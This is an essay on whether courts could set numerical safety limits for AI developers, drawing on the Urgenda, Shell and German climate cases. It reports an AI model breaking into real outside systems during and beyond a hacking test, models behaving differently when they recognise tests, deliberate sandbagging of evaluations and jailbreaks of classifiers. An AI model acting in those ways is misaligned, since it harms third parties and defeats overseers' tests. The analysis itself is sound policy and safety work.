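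In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the company counts operations as California does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The company itself is still covered if it has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations. A 2025 court order to stay below that number would have done little to restrict Anthropic's most capable models.

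### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, for example whether it could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Developers write the thresholds and run most of the tests. Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, although a dangerous capability does no damage if nobody can access it.

Most thresholds contain no figure. One exception is in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, whose highest level for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure general ability on a scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, they timed experts on software tasks and gave the same tasks to models.

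In March 2025 the leading horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, horizons would double ten times during a three-year lawsuit, a thousandfold increase. A claimant who asked for a limit at the start of the case would have to revise it several times before judgment.

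The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically off, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. That margin is acceptable for forecasting, but a developer facing a fine at 40 hours would contest the timings.

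Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, in the way that one more degree always means the same rise in temperature. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A court could order a 25% cut in emissions because every tonne counts equally, but a 25% cut in capability has no agreed meaning.

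Mowshowitz's review describes two measures that gave different pictures of the same unreleased Anthropic model. On a general index of ability, the model was only about a month of normal progress ahead of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models at the time. On a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A judge who relied on the general index would see a minor update, but might want new safeguards if relying on the research test.

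Success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work, either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from extrapolation, because Naam's estimates were not METR's direct results. In its November tests, METR also found weaknesses on tasks where success is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

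Developers can affect a capability score without changing the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes an exercise in which models try to break into a simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt. A developer that wanted a low score could stop each attempt at 10 million tokens and report that the model had failed. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test, or reword the threshold. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in the August report. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable, and worried that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to a weapon, in which the model substitutes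 for scarce human experts.

Even when a threshold is fixed, it may be unclear whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive private data for that review. It also published an accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A court could hardly fine a developer for crossing a threshold when an outside evaluator with that much access can't tell whether its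 models have done so.

An earlier review shows that a judge might find some weak evidence behind a confident conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research and development. The company had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

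### How often a model misbehaves

A rate of harmful or unauthorised behaviour resembles a manufacturing defect rate, a kind of figure courts know well. The tester gives the model many tasks and divides the number of serious failures by the number of tasks. The rate also measures conduct, which the law usually regulates.

The difficulty is choosing the denominator. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

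Anthropic had meanwhile searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three break-ins to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These counts can support very different rates:

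| What counts as a trial | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first scan | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that Anthropic reviewed more closely | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

These figures are all accurate, but they come from different conditions. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet for a hacking task, with its usual safeguards off. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to break into anything. A developer under a court order could improve its rate by running more harmless tasks. An order would therefore have to specify the tasks, the tools available to the model and what counts as a failure.

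A court-ordered target would also have to account for how severe the failures are. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million still fails 100 times a day. Those failures are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit if they are rude emails, but even one a year would be too many if it led to an attack on a hospital.

### Why one in a million takes three million trials

Suppose a judge has settled all of that and orders a developer to keep serious unauthorised actions below one in a million tasks. The tester runs *n* tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

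(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need 4.7 million trials. Three million trials are feasible for short questions with automatic marking, but very expensive for long tasks. AISI's simulated network required 30 million tokens a run, so three million runs would consume 90 trillion tokens, and someone would have to check the results. The developer may also release a new model in the meantime, which would need its own trials.

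The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use, which is false if it recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. The tester then observes failures at a rate of only (1 − *a*)*p*, where *p* is the true failure rate, so a clean record over *n* trials shows only that *p* < 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If the model recognises 99.9% of the tests, three million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000 would if it recognised none, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials puts a limit on the failure rate. Nobody knows how large *a* is for current models, and running more trials does not help to find out.

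Anthropic's August report lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as one limitation of its analysis. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines the company's alignment tests more than the company admits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A judge would need to know which explanation was right before crediting the developer with an improvement.

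A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes nothing is real may act more recklessly than it would in real use, so a rate from such a test could overstate the danger. Testers therefore cannot assume that the error favours the developer.

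Regulators faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU responded by adding tests on real roads. The AI equivalent is to monitor models in actual use, although a model might detect monitoring too. A model can also learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose and investigators could find it in the code.

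METR's October review shows that the current evidence establishes little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the quality of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it cannot show that better evidence is impossible. But a finding of low risk that depends on limited abilities will weaken as the models improve.

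### Safeguard performance

Safeguards are protections around a model, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content). The obvious figure to use is the share of attacks they stop. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules) from 86% to 4.4%. The developer can run the test cheaply after every change, and an outside body can check the result with its own prompts.

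Attackers choose what to try and can try again. If a safeguard lets through one attempt in 100,000 and attempts are independent, someone who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure, and a method that works can spread to thousands of people in a day.

Testers therefore often measure how much effort a jailbreak takes instead. AISI had experts look for a jailbreak that would work across a wide range of requests about biological weapons. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Hours of expert effort are a better measure of the obstacle than a percentage, because a dangerous person has limited time and skill. But the result depends on who the experts are, so a developer could keep the number high by hiring mediocre testers. A new jailbreaking technique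 can also suddenly cut seven hours to minutes.

Test scores also don't show whether the safeguard is switched on where it should be. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company changed its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A claimant might do better to ask for limits on such failures, for instance that screening covers 99.9% of traffic and that no gap lasts longer than a day. Engineers can verify both from the developer's logs. Neither figure measures how likely an attack is to succeed, but unlike the success rate, both can be measured without guessing what attackers will invent.

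### Whether an international report could supply the number

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest AI counterpart to the reports of the IPCC, the climate panel behind the Dutch figure. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. A judge could treat it as a neutral account of the science, much as the German and Dutch courts treated the IPCC's reports.

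The AI report lacks two things that made the IPCC's range useful in court. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but the AI report's writers decide its content, so a government can say it never agreed to the findings. The report also has no equivalent of the scenarios that produced the 25% to 40% range. Nobody can yet say what failure rate or time horizon corresponds to a given chance of catastrophe, and the report avoids recommending policies.

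At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris, but that summit ended in February 2025 without any. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel may one day have more diplomatic weight than the Safety Report, but it too would need governments willing to endorse a figure.

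Cotra doubts that anyone could write such a standard yet. She thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence first. This would also help courts, since a judge cannot weigh a finding if the defendant has redacted the evidence behind it.

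Until then, courts could use the Safety Report as the German court used the expert council's carbon budget, to support a finding that the danger is serious enough to require precautions, but not to set the limit. If governments want a figure that judges can enforce, the rate of serious unauthorised actions is probably the best place to start, because it measures conduct and has a natural unit. Governments would have to agree on the tasks, the number of trials and the ceiling. They would also need a way to estimate how often models recognise a test, which is an unsolved research problem.

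## Extending the duty from states to companies

The European Convention on Human Rights binds only the states that have joined it, so people can complain to the Strasbourg court about a government but not about a company. A factory that poisons its neighbours breaks national law rather than the Convention. The positive obligation behind the Urgenda order therefore does not apply to an oil company or an AI developer. Much of the reasoning would also not fit a company, because the judges relied on the state's power to regulate other people's emissions and on what the state had accepted at climate conferences.

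Dutch law offers an indirect way to extend the duty to companies. Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, the basis of the first Urgenda judgment, holds both companies and the state to an unwritten standard of care. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) explained in its judgment on the oil company Shell that judges may use human rights to decide what this standard requires, because the values behind those rights matter to society as a whole. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect. The right still binds only the state, but it influences how much care one private party owes another. This resembles the "reflex effect" that treaties had in the first Urgenda judgment.

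### The 2021 order against Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and other campaign groups sued Shell in 2019, when the company had its headquarters in The Hague. The groups wanted Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019.

The usual accounting standard divides a company's emissions into three classes. Scope 1 covers its own installations, scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain. For an oil company, scope 3 emissions come mostly from customers burning its fuel. About 90% of Shell's emissions come from its customers, according to Insurance Journal.

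On 26 May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to make the full 45% cut across all three scopes. The figure came from the UN climate panel's scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, in which global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% by 2030. The court required Shell to achieve the cut in the group's own emissions, but imposed only a "significant best-efforts obligation" for those of its suppliers and customers. Most of Shell's emissions therefore fell under a weaker duty than the one the Dutch state owed under Urgenda. The order applied immediately, although Shell appealed.

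### A duty without a percentage

On 12 November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order but upheld the duty. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that this right helps determine what Shell owes to other people. How much a company must do depends on how serious the danger is, how much the company has contributed to it and how much it can do about it. The judges expected more of Shell than of most companies because it has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century.

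The court also relied on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Neither is legally binding, but Shell had endorsed both. The court concluded that companies like Shell must limit their emissions even where no statute requires it.

Shell objected that climate policy belongs to the legislature, which had chosen emissions trading and reporting duties over fixed percentages for individual companies. The judges replied that neither the European nor the Dutch legislature had declared those rules exhaustive, so a company that obeys them may still have a duty to cut emissions further. A court must take the rules into account when deciding how much further. The district court had done so by exempting the emissions that the EU's trading system already covered.

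The claim about Shell's own emissions failed because Shell was already cutting them, and a court can forbid a future breach only if there is a threat of one. Shell had a target of halving its scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2016 and 2030, which Milieudefensie accepted was equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019. By the end of 2023, Shell had cut them by 31% from 2016. Milieudefensie pointed out that the company had weakened its targets before, but the judges did not think this was enough to show that it would probably fall short of a 45% cut.

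The claim about customers' emissions failed because the judges found no specific percentage by which Shell had to cut them. They accepted a broad consensus that the world has to cut emissions by 45%, but this is an average across all countries and industries, and Shell's situation differs from the average. Shell sells no coal, so if it supplies gas to a power station that used to burn another company's coal, its scope 3 emissions rise while the world's may fall. Shell also has many customers in transport and heating, where replacing fossil fuels takes longer than in electricity generation.

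Milieudefensie then argued for a percentage specific to oil and gas. By its own recalculation, expert estimates of the necessary cut by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, an organisation of energy-consuming countries, projected that oil emissions would have to fall by 35% and gas emissions by 18%, but two years later it projected 28% and 23%. The judges declined to turn a forecast into a binding standard for one company because the forecasts were not written for that purpose.

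All the figures in Milieudefensie's ranges are above 25%, the lowest cut it had asked for as a fallback. The judges could perhaps have enforced 25% as a minimum, as the Urgenda courts did. But Shell disputed the recalculation and cited EU plans that implied cuts of only 12% for oil and 18% for gas. Governments had repeatedly endorsed a range for developed countries but never for oil companies. The coal example also shows that ordering even a low percentage cut could be wrong for a particular seller.

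The precautionary principle did not help the case against Shell either. The judges said that it applies when an activity's effects are uncertain. Here the effects of emissions were known, and the uncertainty was about the standard Shell had to meet. The court would not resolve that uncertainty against a private company.

The judges also considered Shell's investments in oil and gas, which the groups had not asked them to rule on. Shell planned to spend about $40 billion on production between 2023 and 2025 and another $60 billion by 2030, more than half of it on fields that were not yet producing. Once a company has paid for such a field, it has a strong incentive to keep pumping for decades. The judges thought these investments "may be at odds with" Shell's duty of care, but did not decide the point because the claim concerned only percentage cuts in emissions.

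Milieudefensie acted on that hint in April 2026, when it filed a second suit against Shell, as NL Times's *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026) reports. Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell* adds that the group counts 700 undeveloped oil and gas fields in which Shell has an interest, and considers the company's expansion plans contrary to the duty established on appeal. The judge can rule on this claim without setting a percentage, because the only question is whether opening new fields is compatible with the duty.

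### The Supreme Court hearing of May 2026

Milieudefensie also appealed to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, which heard the first case on 22 May 2026. The group argued that a duty without a target commits Shell to too little. In a statement that day, Milieudefensie (2026) said that the law gives judges a solid basis for setting a specific percentage, and that people will not be truly protected without one. Shell mainly argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for individual companies. It agrees that climate change requires urgent action but believes the appeal court's decision was right, including for energy security.

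Energy security took up part of the hearing because the war on Iran had disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that such crises show the danger of depending on oil and gas, and that Shell would invest in sustainable energy if it cared about secure supplies.

The Supreme Court reviews whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. It does not hear new evidence, so it is unlikely to choose a percentage itself. Before it rules, an independent adviser called the advocate general publishes an opinion, which the judges often follow but are not bound by. According to Insurance Journal's report on the hearing, the opinion was expected later in 2026 and the judgment in early 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives later dates, with the opinion by the end of March 2027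 and the judgment between April and September. Donovan (2026) noted in *Big Oil on Trial* that the case was still pending in mid-October, and the advocate general does not appear to have published an opinion by early December.

### German car makers, RWE and TotalEnergies

In Germany, three directors of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe tried to apply Neubauer to companies. They sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz to stop them from selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030. They argued that each car uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, so a later parliament will have to restrict people's lives more severely. They said this violated their general right of personality, which protects self-determination and which German civil courts enforce between private parties.

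The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, rejected both suits on 23 March 2026. The claimants in the BMW case also wanted a limit of 604 million tonnes on the total carbon dioxide emitted until October 2030 by cars that BMW had sold since the start of 2022 (BGH, *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor*, 2026). BMW sold 2.88% of the world's cars in 2019, and cars produced 7.42% of global carbon dioxide emissions, which gives BMW's cars a share of about 0.2%.

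The judges thought the right of personality could probably cover such a complaint. But the freedom argument works only against a party subject to a carbon budget, because without one, today's emissions don't make later restrictions legally unavoidable. Germany as a whole has such a budget. The German states and the transport sector do not, and the Constitutional Court had already refused to apply the argument to them. The BGH held that it applied even less to a single company. If parliament later restricts people's freedom, that will be its decision, not BMW's. The judges also thought a lawsuit between two parties was poorly suited to dividing the burden of cutting emissions among everybody.

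Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) criticises parts of this reasoning. The Constitutional Court had derived Germany's budget from facts and general rules, so the BGH might have tried to do the same for BMW instead of noting that no statute contained one. It also seems too simple to treat future restrictions as parliament's doing alone when the companies' emissions help make them necessary. But the article stresses how unusual the claim was. The three directors did not complain that BMW's emissions would damage their health or property, so the BGH did not decide whether such a claim could succeed.

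A German appeal court had been more receptive to a claim about property. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, feared that a glacial lake would burst and flood his house. He asked the energy company RWE to pay about half a percent of the cost of protection, matching its share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house at only about 1% over 30 years. But the court accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable for a specific danger to property, including the cost of preventing it, even if the property is abroad (Weil, *Climate litigation on the rise*). The claimant has to prove causation.

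A 1% chance over 30 years is roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, more than 300 times the risk of death that Dutch planners allow a chemical plant to impose on its neighbours. The figures measure different harms, because the expected flood would have been shallow and would not have threatened the building. Even so, someone seeking an order against a private company may have to prove a much larger risk than a regulator would tolerate.

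A 2017 law requires very large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights, health and the environment, and lets courts enforce it. Campaign groups used it to sue the oil company TotalEnergies, hoping to block new exploration and production. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for the emissions its customers cause by burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). The ruling supports the Dutch view that an oil company has some responsibility for how its products are used after sale, but the French judges could rely on a statute, while the Dutch judges had only an open standard of care.

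### The argument that others would cause the harm anyway

Governments and companies have both used the substitution defence, the argument that an order is useless because others would cause the same harm anyway. It failed in Urgenda and Neubauer but helped Shell win its appeal.

In Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court held that each state must do its own part, however small its emissions. Otherwise each country could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and none would have to act.

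The state's better version of the argument concerned the European market in emission allowances. If the Netherlands closes a coal-fired power station, the operator of a Polish plant may buy the unused allowances and emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one side of a waterbed raises the other. The appeal judges in Urgenda were not persuaded that other countries would use up everything the Netherlands saved.

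Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in Neubauer. Germany emits about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide and cannot stop warming alone, but the court held that it may not escape its responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere. Because a solution depends on all countries, each must avoid giving the others a reason to hold back, and a country that cuts its own emissions makes it easier for others to trust an agreement. This part of the reasoning concerns governments, which negotiate with one another, so it applies much less to competing oil companies.

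Dutch law had nevertheless applied the idea of shared responsibility to a company long before the climate cases. A French potash mine discharged salt into the Rhine, damaging the crops of Dutch growers who used the river water. Other polluters also discharged salt, and in 1988 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the mine liable in proportion to its share. But the growers' claim concerned past discharges, and no competitor could have taken the mine's place after the event. Lliuya's claim likewise concerned RWE's past emissions. Substitution becomes a serious problem only when a claimant asks a court to prevent future conduct.

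Milieudefensie had difficulty showing that an order against Shell would reduce emissions. Under Article 3:303 of the Dutch Civil Code, a claimant must have a sufficient interest in the claim. The Hague Court of Appeal tested this by comparing what would happen with and without the order. Only a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself. The rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore comply by reselling less, in which case another trader would sell the same fuel to the same customers.

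Shell's expert supported this with the example of Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy affected the oil market for only a few months before others took over Enron's business. Milieudefensie's experts replied that Shell, with its tankers, refineries and storage terminals, is much harder to replace. They also cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences for fossil fuel extraction, the world would consume 0.2 to 0.6 tonnes less for every tonne of production lost, because other producers would make up only part of the difference.

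If an order removes a quantity *Q* and others replace a share *r* of it, the real reduction is *Q*(1 − *r*). In the American study, *r* lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so a production cut of 100 million tonnes reduces consumption by 20 to 60 million. For oil that Shell resells, the judges saw no proof that *r* was below 1, and if *r* is 1 the reduction is zero. They accepted that competitors replace lost production less easily than lost sales, but the order did not require Shell to produce less. They also dismissed as too speculative the idea that an order would discourage other investors.

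Leaving the choice of measures to the defendant helped the Urgenda order survive but contributed to the Shell order's failure. A state can't meet a national target by shifting emissions to another emitter within its borders, because they still count towards the national total. A company's total excludes its competitors' emissions, so Shell could have met its target by giving up business that competitors then took over. Milieudefensie might have avoided this problem by asking for a limit on Shell's own production, and its second suit does aim at new fields.

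### How substitution would work for AI

Competitors could replace much of what an AI developer sells. If a court forced one company to withdraw a model, many customers would switch to another company's the next day, and the defendant would cite Enron.

How well the defence works depends on the kind of harm. If four models could each help a terrorist make a biological weapon, ordering one developer to add a filter would achieve little, because the terrorist could use another model. This is close to the case of the resold oil. The order would make a difference only if the defendant's model were clearly more capable than the others or easier to use for this purpose, and then only until a competitor caught up.

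The climate courts needed a theory of shared responsibility because no single company's emissions could cause dangerous warming on their own. A claimant may not need such a theory if the danger is that an AI developer's own system escapes its control, because that system might cause a disaster by itself, however carefully the rest of the industry behaves.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. An order that brings one developer's risk down to 0.1% lowers the total to 4.0%, even if the other four change nothing. But the benefit disappears if the order drives all of that developer's customers to its four rivals and their risks rise in proportion to 1.25% each, which brings the total back to 4.9%. If the rivals are also less careful, the total ends up higher than before the order.

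Developers often make this last argument, that a cautious company must stay at the front because a reckless one would take its place. In a Dutch court, it would be strong against an order to stop developing AI but much weaker against an order to test models in a properly isolated environment, which would burden the developer without driving away its customers. Under the Shell judgment, the claimant would need evidence that the order would reduce the overall risk, and could not simply hope that other developers would follow the example.

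A claimant could also sue several developers together. Thousands of companies trade oil, but only a handful train the most capable AI models, so a suit against the leading three or four would cover most of the immediate substitutes for any one of them. Chinese developers would remain as substitutes, and a Dutch court would have little practical power over them.

### What a claimant could use against an AI developer today

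The most useful part of the Shell judgment is the duty itself, which depends on the seriousness of the danger, the company's contribution to it and its power to reduce it. A frontier developer meets the second and third factors at least as clearly as Shell does, because it builds the system and decides how to train, test and release it. The test from the open cellar hatch case fitted the Dutch state poorly, but it suits a company that creates a danger itself. The claimant would struggle with the first factor, because the judges called climate change the greatest issue of our time and no court has said anything comparable about AI.

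Courts could use voluntary commitments against AI developers as they used the UN and OECD texts against Shell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made the Seoul commitments of 2024 and signed the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that has promised to define an intolerable level of risk and keep its models below that level can hardly argue that a careful company would not do so.

The court also rejected Shell's argument that it cannot control what customers do with its fuel. It held that Shell would answer for what it sells and how it influences its customers' choices, but not for the customers' own conduct. A court would probably give the same answer to a developer whose customers misuse a model. The developer also has more control than an oil company because it can refuse a request or close an account, whereas Shell can't stop a driver from burning petrol already in the tank. Publishing the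 model's weights gives up most of that control, but the developer decides whether to publish them.

The ruling that existing legislation is not exhaustive helps claimants, but it is less secure for AI. The BGH reached a different conclusion about cars because it thought an EU regulation on vehicle emissions settled exactly the conduct in dispute. A developer would argue the same about the AI Act. It could also cite the Act's first recital, under which member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The claimant could reply that a recital is not an operative rule, and that a general duty of care applies to every business rather than specifically restricting AI. No court has settled this, and the developer's argument gets stronger the closer the requested order is to something the Act already regulates.

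A threatened breach may be unexpectedly hard to prove. A developer could publish its own strict limit, show that it is on course to meet it and ask the judge to dismiss the claim, as Shell did with its scope 1 and 2 emissions. Evidence that the company had relaxed its commitments in the past would not be enough on its own. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would help the claimant because they happened in the developers' own tests. Like scope 1 emissions, they cannot be blamed on customers or a competitor. Each company would answer that it has since corrected the problem, and the claimant would have to show that similar failures remain likely.

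A claimant seeking a numerical target for an AI developer would probably fare worse than Milieudefensie did against Shell. Milieudefensie had a global percentage that nobody seriously disputed, but failed because it could not apply that figure to one company. AI has no agreed global figure. The court's narrow view of precaution adds to the difficulty, since a claimant can't use the danger of AI to make up for the lack of a standard. A claim against a particular practice, like the suit over new oil fields, would avoid the problem. It might ask the court to forbid cyberattack tests on systems with a live internet connection.

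A Dutch court would also need jurisdiction over the developer. Shell had its headquarters in The Hague when Milieudefensie sued, and the district court could apply Dutch law because Shell had set its climate policy there, but the leading American developers decide their safety policy in California. In 1976 the European Court of Justice let the Rhine growers sue the French mine in the Netherlands, because people can sue where the damage occurs as well as where its cause lies. Dutch law has a similar rule for defendants outside Europe, and it covers threatened damage. A Dutch claimant could therefore probably sue a Californian developer in a Dutch court, under Dutch law, over a danger to people in the Netherlands. The judge might well limit any order to what the company does on the Dutch market, which would offer little protection against a system that could cause damage from a data centre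 in Texas.

In Germany the prospects are worse for now. The BMW judgment rules out using the freedom argument against a company where no binding budget exists, and nobody is subject to one for AI. A German claimant would do better to start from the RWE case and show a specific danger to life, health or property.

### What the Supreme Court could change

The appeal court rejected the claim about customers' emissions because it could not identify a percentage reduction to order and because the order might achieve nothing. Either reason was enough on its own, so Milieudefensie has to overcome both to win on that point.

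If the Supreme Court dismisses the appeal, large contributors to a grave danger will still owe a duty of care under Dutch law, but claimants will not be able to obtain a percentage target without a consensus that covers the particular company. AI claimants would then have good reason to challenge specific practices instead of seeking numerical targets. The second Shell suit would test whether that approach works.

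The judges could also accept Shell's broader argument that only lawmakers may set such limits. This would bring the Netherlands close to the German position. Someone harmed by an AI system could still sue for negligence, and a judge could still stop a concrete and imminent danger. But litigants who want courts to derive safety targets for companies from human rights would lose their most important precedent.

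AI claimants would benefit most if the Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court gave up too easily on setting a number. It might hold that if a duty exists and every serious estimate lies above some level, judges must enforce at least that level, as they did in Urgenda. It would then probably send the case to another appeal court to determine the figure, with little time left before 2030. Under such a ruling, an AI claimant would need experts to agree only on a level they all consider too dangerous, rather than on a safety threshold. Agreement would still be hard to reach on the risk of catastrophe, which some experts put near zero, but it is more realistic for a narrow measure such as how often an agent breaks into outside systems.

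A ruling on substitution by the Dutch Supreme Court could matter even if Shell wins on the percentage. The court might extend to companies the Urgenda principle that everyone must do their part, so that a defendant could not excuse itself by arguing that competitors would cause the same harm. AI developers would then lose the argument that a less careful rival would replace them. If the court instead approves comparing what would happen with and without the order, every claimant will need evidence about how the market would react.

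The judges may also refer questions to the European Court of Justice, such as whether EU climate legislation leaves room for a stricter national duty of care. That would delay the judgment, probably by more than a year. Lawyers on both sides of an AI case would immediately apply the European court's answer to the AI Act, even though it would concern climate law.

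## The American lawsuits that ask courts to restrain AI developers

Claimants in the United States have begun suing AI developers directly while the Shell case awaits a ruling in The Hague. Between June and November 2026, ten states and four nonprofit groups asked judges to restrain the developers.

| Filed in 2026 | Claimant | Defendants | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance |
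| 14 October | Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection |
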